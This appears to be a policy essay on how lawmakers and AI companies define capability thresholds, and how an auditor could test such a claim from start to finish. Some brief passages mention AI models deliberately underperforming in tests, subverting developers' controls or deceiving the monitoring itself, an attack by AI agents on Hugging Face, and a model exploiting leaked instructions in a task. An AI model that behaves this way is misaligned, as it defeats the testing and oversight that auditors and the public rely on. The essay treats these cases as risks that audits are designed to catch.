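Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. By this formula, training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

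The second estimate comes from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in total. A large false figure would be hard to reconcile with the company's electricity bills and purchase records. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. Developers can also calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

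Compute is a poor measure of capability, however. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. By the same formula, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

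Training compute also does not reflect changes made after training. Two ordinary memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any more training, so a threshold based on training compute treats both versions of Sol as the same system.

Compute still works reasonably well as a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a small but dangerous model is a more serious error, and the Commission's power to designate such a model helps only if someone notices it.

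### Frontier models in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, starts with a definition much like the European one. A "foundation model" is one that a developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU presumption but fall outside the Californian law.

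California's law applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is a measure of company size rather than model capability. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

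The federal government has taken a different approach, using a secret test of capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to have their models assessed and to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

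Keeping the benchmark secret prevents a developer from training its model on the questions, but it also means outsiders can't check the benchmark for errors or see whether the pass mark has moved. That may not matter much under a voluntary scheme, but if a later law placed real restrictions on covered models, developers would want someone with clearance to audit the benchmark.

### What "superintelligence" means in Washington

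On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies that train and deploy "frontier models" to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments do not depend on whether a system is superintelligent, and the long passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* do not define the term. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not specify a single testing method or a common auditor. An auditor could verify that a company has a board committee but would have no capability claim to test.

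An executive order of the same day does define "Super Intelligence". As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it gives the term the meaning that a federal statute already gives "artificial intelligence". The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so the order's definition includes email spam filters.

This is fully auditable but provides no information about capability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. Meanwhile, a company could advertise its product as "super intelligence" and correctly say that the federal government uses the same term for it.

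Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use "superintelligence" in its usual, much stronger sense. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The proposal had no bill number when they presented it in September.

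### OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities

Leading AI companies also set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. Under the April 2025 version, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

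In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the process. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

The part of this definition about exploits is unusually easy to test. An auditor can check whether an exploit gets into a system, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on an isolated copy. The test needs no human comparison group or theory of intelligence. The definition's weak point is the word "many", which doesn't settle whether breaking into 6 of 20 hardened systems is enough. The auditor would also need a list of systems and a rule for what counts as hardened, and the developer could not safely publish the exploits as proof.

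OpenAI's August statement also shows that a company can act before it has proof. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "has shown", so a developer that applies safeguards at that point accepts some false alarms. A Critical designation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has met every part of the definition.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it causes a sustained doubling in the speed of AI development. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not done so.

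Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explained the arithmetic behind a similar threshold. The company estimated that "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, two years of progress in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

An auditor would find a model's effect on the speed of research much harder to check than a working exploit, because nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without the model. If a company's progress doubles in a year when it also triples its computing power and hires 500 researchers, the model may have contributed little.

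Measuring how much faster individual employees work does not establish whether a model crosses the threshold either. Suppose coding takes up half of research time and a model makes it ten times faster. Research then takes 55% of the original time, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If coding took up 60% of the time instead, the same tenfold improvement would make research 2.2 times faster and cross the threshold. The result can therefore depend on an estimate of how much research time goes to coding.

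Evidence of this kind has come partly from the developer's own staff. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about an older threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. None thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. Their median estimate was that the model increased their own productivity by 100%. The sample was so small that, even if it was random, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed about the threshold, at 95% confidence. Employees of one company also share information and incentives, so an auditor would want records of completed projects as well.

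OpenAI's framework sets a different threshold for the same danger. Its Critical level for AI self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that tripled the pace of research without being a superhuman researcher would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Even if both companies reported their results honestly, a reader who saw only "threshold met" and "threshold not met" would draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more capable.

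These policies have some legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own policies. A company that materially changes its policy must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law holds companies to their definitions but doesn't require good ones, so a company could easily comply with a threshold that no system could ever reach.

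### Named dangers or general capability

If named capabilities are easier to test, lawmakers might do better to drop the term "AGI". In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and leads to "generality debt", in which people who aim for a general system put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to evaluate it. Their paper is about research goals, but legislators who wrote "AGI" into a law would put off the same decisions and leave them to a court.

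In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of an AGI threshold. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because everyone could see that it had happened and what it meant. They expect no comparable event for AGI, because the effects of AI depend on how people deploy it, and deployment takes years. A regulator could not determine which safeguard to require from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

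The strongest practical argument for naming specific capabilities seems to be that it helps people choose safeguards, which calling a model "general" does not. A model that can write exploits calls for access controls and time for defenders to patch their systems. A model that can help make a pathogen calls for different filters and perhaps for checks on companies that sell DNA.

Naming a dangerous capability does not fully define it. The capacity to "deceive humans", one of the Sanders–Casar precursors, could cover any chatbot that can bluff at poker. The bill's sponsors presumably mean something more serious, such as hiding dangerous behaviour from testers, and the law would have to specify how to test for that.

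The counterargument is that a list contains only dangers somebody has thought of. The hazard analysis for the Boeing 737 MAX included unwanted activation of MCAS, a single function on a single type of aircraft, and still misjudged it. General models can fail in far more ways. Twenty separate skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testers can't examine every combination for possible misuse. Jakub Pachocki's admission that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity also supports this argument.

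Some harms may also come from generality itself. Suppose a model can do ordinary office work for weeks without supervision, and a criminal runs 10,000 copies, each of which exchanges friendly messages with a lonely person and eventually asks for money. No message requires dangerous knowledge, and tests for dangerous cyber or biological abilities would not flag the model. The danger comes from competence, persistence and low cost, which would show up in a measure of general capability but not in a list of weapons.

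Neither argument requires a law to contain the word AGI. A broad measure of generality can determine which developers must look for dangers, and named capabilities can determine what they must do about any they find. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already works roughly this way. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk must assess four named dangers (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and search for others.

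The weak part of that arrangement is using compute to decide which developers have to test their models. Once a model exists, its measured success across a published list of fields and task lengths would be a better filter. Compute could remain as an early warning before training. The filter doesn't have to be very precise if it only triggers more testing.

A ban is different because a mistake either prohibits a legitimate product or allows what the law was meant to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but proposes to enforce its ban mainly by restricting the scale of training and certain research. A government can check compliance with those limits before a superintelligent system exists, but the limits would also stop many systems that would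 never have become superintelligent.

Congress may soon have to define recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human work. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to cover it. The revised bill would require developers to disclose this use of AI and submit to audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An auditor would need to know how much human work counts as "little", and whether the duty begins when research goes twice as fast, as in Anthropic's policy, or five times as fast, as in OpenAI's.

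## Auditing a capability claim from start to finish

The definitions that companies and lawmakers use today leave much of the checking procedure unspecified. The invented clause below shows what a complete audit would involve and where a developer and an auditor would disagree. It covers only three abilities to keep the example short, and a real definition would need more.

> **Illustration (definition 1.0).** Assistant X, build 4.2, has "general office capability" if it completes at least 70% of 400 tasks in each of three abilities: planning a project, learning unfamiliar software, and following instructions it received two days earlier. The 70% pass mark is the median score of 500 adults with upper secondary education who had the same tools. X runs in version 3 of the harness that all customers can use, with no human help and at most $20 per attempt. It attempts each task three times, and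 its score is the average. A system whose true success rate in any ability is 65% or lower must have at most a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose X's developer claims that its product meets this definition, because a large customer will pay more if it does.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who can only send questions to X must rely on the developer's statements for almost everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

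| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, and limited internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
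| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

As in the Common Criteria scheme, a higher level means a more thorough examination, not a better result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 immediately achievable and described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments and would benefit from more demand for audits.

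The levels apply to claims about safety and security, but they suit capability claims too. Level 2 seems right for X. The auditor could measure the system's success rate with little more than a customer's access, but also has to check the training data for leaked tasks and confirm that customers get the same system. A claim that the developer has not reached the capability would need level 3, because the developer might have a stronger version that it hasn't disclosed.

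### Registering the protocol and identifying the system

Before the first run, the auditor deposits a dated copy of the protocol with a third party. It contains the clause, the prompts, the rule for drawing tasks, the grading instructions and a definition of cheating. The auditor must also see how the 500 adults were recruited and what they scored. If the developer thinks the harness is outdated or the adults were unusually skilled, it must object at this stage, because nobody can later tell an honest objection from an attempt to escape a bad result.

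OpenAI has endorsed much of this. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments should disclose the system, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Its playbook for third-party evaluations adds that reports should specify which claim the test was designed to examine.

Next, the auditor must confirm that build 4.2 is what customers use, by comparing the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers with the registered one. Brundage and colleagues also suggest building a statistical signature of the audited model. For example, the auditor could ask the audited model and the public product the same 1,000 questions and compare how often they give each answer. The developer might blame a mismatch on a safety filter that only the public product has, so the protocol should specify that X includes every filter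 a paying customer gets.

### Keeping the test items secret

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows why it matters who has access to the test items. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many people learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either.

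Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. For the harder Tier 4, it kept 20 problems from OpenAI altogether. Epoch promised to disclose funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about them before they took part.

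There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders can't verify a verbal promise. Withholding only the solutions is also weak protection, since a company can pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Keeping 20 problems hidden is better, but the sample is small. A model would have to score nearly 30 percentage points higher on the 30 or so problems the developer has seen than on the hidden ones to make chance an unlikely explanation.

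In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and got about 10%. Possible reasons for the difference from OpenAI's result included a different version of the model, more computing power in OpenAI's test, a stronger harness and a different selection of problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed, because no protocol had fixed them in advance.

For X, an independent body should hold the task bank, and the auditor must see a record of everyone who has opened it. Running the test on the developer's servers still exposes the tasks to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the developer cannot watch the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Until this approach works for large models, the auditor should use each task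 in only one audit.

The developer can fairly complain that it has no way to find errors in secret tasks. An expert whom both sides accept could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Running and grading the tasks

Three attempts at each of 1,200 tasks make 3,600 attempts, which cost at most $72,000. The auditor must see the full record of every attempt, including those that crashed. If the developer wants to repeat attempts that failed because of a slow server, the auditor should allow this only if the logs show a fault outside X, and should then repeat every attempt the fault affected, including the successful ones.

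Someone also has to judge whether a project plan is good enough. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of judge can matter. Their group at Microsoft built software that takes a written specification of an audit, generates the test cases, runs them and calculates a rate. The specification records what counts as the behaviour, who plays the user, who judges and how much evidence the judge needs.

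In a case study on deception, a language model played the user in 120 six-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, and another model judged whether GPT-5.5 had misled the user.

| What the researchers changed | Conversations judged free of deception |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline, with GPT-5.5 as its own judge) | 82% |
| Repeated the judging of the same conversations | 81–83% |
| Generated new conversations with the same settings | 82–87% |
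| Used a different model as the simulated user | Over 90% |
| Used different judges on the same conversations | 80–95% |
| Required less or more evidence of deception | About 80% to over 90% |

The judges also disagreed about which model was best. With GPT-5.5 as judge, GPT-5.5 came first with 82%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with 64%. With Opus 4.7 as judge, Opus 4.7 came first with 97%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 80%. These two judges' totals for the GPT-5.5 conversations were two points apart, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

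Longer marking schemes can also lower the result, because a conversation fails if it breaks any rule, and each extra rule gives the judge another chance to report a violation by mistake.

The case study is small and concerns deception, but open-ended tests of ability have the same problem. X needs 70%, so a 15-point difference between judges could easily decide the verdict. Fogliato and colleagues point out that their confidence intervals don't account for the judge's errors. The auditor should name the judge in the protocol, check it against human grades and see whether a second judge would reverse the verdict. If so, people should grade the disputed tasks. The developer may challenge individual grades, but it shouldn't be able to choose a new judge after seeing them.

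### Checking the logs for cheating

The auditor must have access to complete logs, including X's commands and any private reasoning that the developer can record. Reading 3,600 logs at ten minutes each would take 600 hours, so the auditor will want help from AI. METR relied heavily on AI agents when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, wrote that the AI analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

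A safer procedure is to have software flag suspicious logs and have people read all of those, plus a random sample of 300 others. If the readers find no cheating in those 300, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the unflagged logs contain cheating.

Suppose X succeeds at 78% of the planning tasks and 75% of the software tasks. On the memory tasks, it averages 288 out of 400, or 72%. But the auditor finds in the logs that the testers accidentally left the original instructions in the task folder for 12 tasks, and that X read them and succeeded every time. If the auditor counts these as failures, X gets 276 out of 400, or 69%, and fails. The developer replies that any sensible office assistant would look in the folder.

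### Probing elicitation

Poor elicitation can only hurt a developer that claims attainment, so X's developer has good reason to point out bad prompts during the trial runs. The auditor's main concern is whether X got help that isn't available to customers, such as a special memory setting.

To audit a claim that a model does not meet the definition, the auditor must see a record of every attempt to improve its score and must be able to make new attempts. Brundage and colleagues think this may require versions without safety filters, access to the model's weights and permission to train it further. The auditor must also look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. The developer could object that a retrained model is no longer its product. If the definition is used to impose a safety duty, it could count any improvement that a customer, or someone who stole the model, could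 achieve for less than a stated sum.

### The verdict and the appeal

The dispute about the 12 tasks goes to a panel that both sides accepted before the test. The panel must see the registered protocol, the logs and the grades. In this example, the protocol defines cheating as opening files outside the task folder, so X did not cheat. But the 12 tasks did not test memory, so the panel discards them and draws 12 replacements. X succeeds at 8 of them on average, which brings its total to 284 out of 400, or 71%, and it passes.

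The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 75%, so X's true rate may be below the pass mark. The definition allows for this, because a system with a true rate of 65% would reach 70% no more than about 2% of the time, and the definition tolerates 5%. The certificate should still report the interval. A customer who would find it too wide should ask for a larger margin before the test.

Disputes about access also need to be settled quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation, and want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If X's developer withheld the logs for the memory tasks, the auditor could refuse to count X's successes on those tasks.

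### Re-testing after an update

A month later the developer releases build 4.3, which the certificate does not cover. Brundage and colleagues argue that each finding should list the conditions it depends on, and should lapse or be downgraded when those conditions change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The auditor could test X once on each of 100 new tasks per ability and repeat the full test if any score falls below 65%. If X's true success rate on memory tasks were still 71%, the memory sample would trigger an unnecessary full test about 8% of the time. If the rate had dropped to 61%, the sample would detect the drop about three times out of four. The auditor must see the developer's record of releases, since an unreported update would escape the check. The developer could argue that it should not lose its certificate over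 a trivial update, and a provisional certificate during the sample test would be a fair compromise.

### What access evaluators get in practice

Such an audit depends on access that only the developer can give. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

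Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but Anthropic can require that some sensitive findings be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

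METR's earlier study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research shows how redactions affect an audit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the finding as development about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained doubling caused by AI, so whether the finding meets it depends on the details. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

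Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other companies how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but a second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality terms, which would help readers without giving competitors the details.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study one large training run. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety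 agreement with four firms*).

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

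The publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but considers them well short of Altman's promise, and notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The pilots also don't audit whether a system meets a definition of general capability.

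Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still have a less obvious conflict of interest, because it may want the company to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI has so few large developers that specialist auditors may struggle to stay below that threshold. X's developer could instead pay into a fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor.

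### Audit laws and accredited laboratories

California and Illinois have begun to write rules for auditors. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to CalMatters, the June version of AB 1405 also protected whistleblowers at audit firms and let the state remove an auditor for violations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

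An honest, independent auditor may still run a test badly. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers competence. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory has qualified staff, has validated its methods and evaluates the uncertainty of its results. When the laboratory reports a pass or a failure, it must use a decision rule that accounts for that uncertainty. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test crash helmets can't use that accreditation for toys.

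The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. If two laboratories ran X on the same 400 tasks and got 71% and 64%, the gap would be too large to blame on chance, and they would have to find out whose procedure was wrong. Accreditation would show that a laboratory can carry out the test properly, but not that the tasks measure general capability.

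Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit AI auditors and a separate body to oversee them, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

### Who should own the definition

Developers know their systems best and can tell when a harness is obsolete or a task has an unintended shortcut, but they also profit from a favorable verdict. Regulators can compel access and attach legal consequences, though they often lack technical staff and their priorities change after elections. Independent bodies have less at stake, but the FrontierMath case shows that they can depend on a developer's money and sign contracts that keep them silent. Benchmark makers may also want their benchmark to remain important.

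Dividing the work is probably best. An independent body with several sources of funding would write and revise the definition. A regulator, or the parties to a contract, would adopt a numbered version of it. Developers would submit objections and evidence in public. The auditor would have no vote on the wording. DAF-AGI, the framework for inspecting definitions, already records who fills these roles.

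### Revising the definition after results are known

Any definition will need changes as models improve and people find mistakes. A version number, a date and a written reason for each change let outsiders see whether the owner corrected an error or moved the pass mark because it disliked a result.

Suppose someone finds that the answer keys for 15 of X's memory tasks accepted bad answers, and X had received credit for all 15. The auditor applied definition 1.0 incorrectly, so the old verdict has to change. Without those tasks, X has 269 successes out of 385, or 69.9%, and loses its certificate. The auditor must also remove the tasks for every other system that took them, whether that raises or lowers its score.

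Now suppose the answer keys were fine, but critics argue that skilled office workers would be a better comparison group and that the pass mark should be 80%. They may be right. The owner can adopt these changes as definition 2.0, but X still meets definition 1.0, and its developer may advertise that as long as it names the version. It would be unfair to call X a failure under a standard that did not exist when it was tested.

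Some changes are harder to classify. ARC Prize's switch from the second-best player to the median player as its human baseline was legitimate, but it would have changed the verdict on a system near the human level. It helps to ask whether the definition's owner would have made the same change if the latest system had done much better or much worse. Outsiders can't know this directly, so the procedure has to provide the evidence. The owner could revise the definition once a year, publish the proposal before the next results arrive, and run the old and new versions on the same systems to show which verdicts change.

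A definition that triggers safety duties may need a faster revision process. If a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, a regulator shouldn't have to wait for the annual revision. It could issue an emergency version that takes effect immediately, without penalising developers who had relied on the old one.
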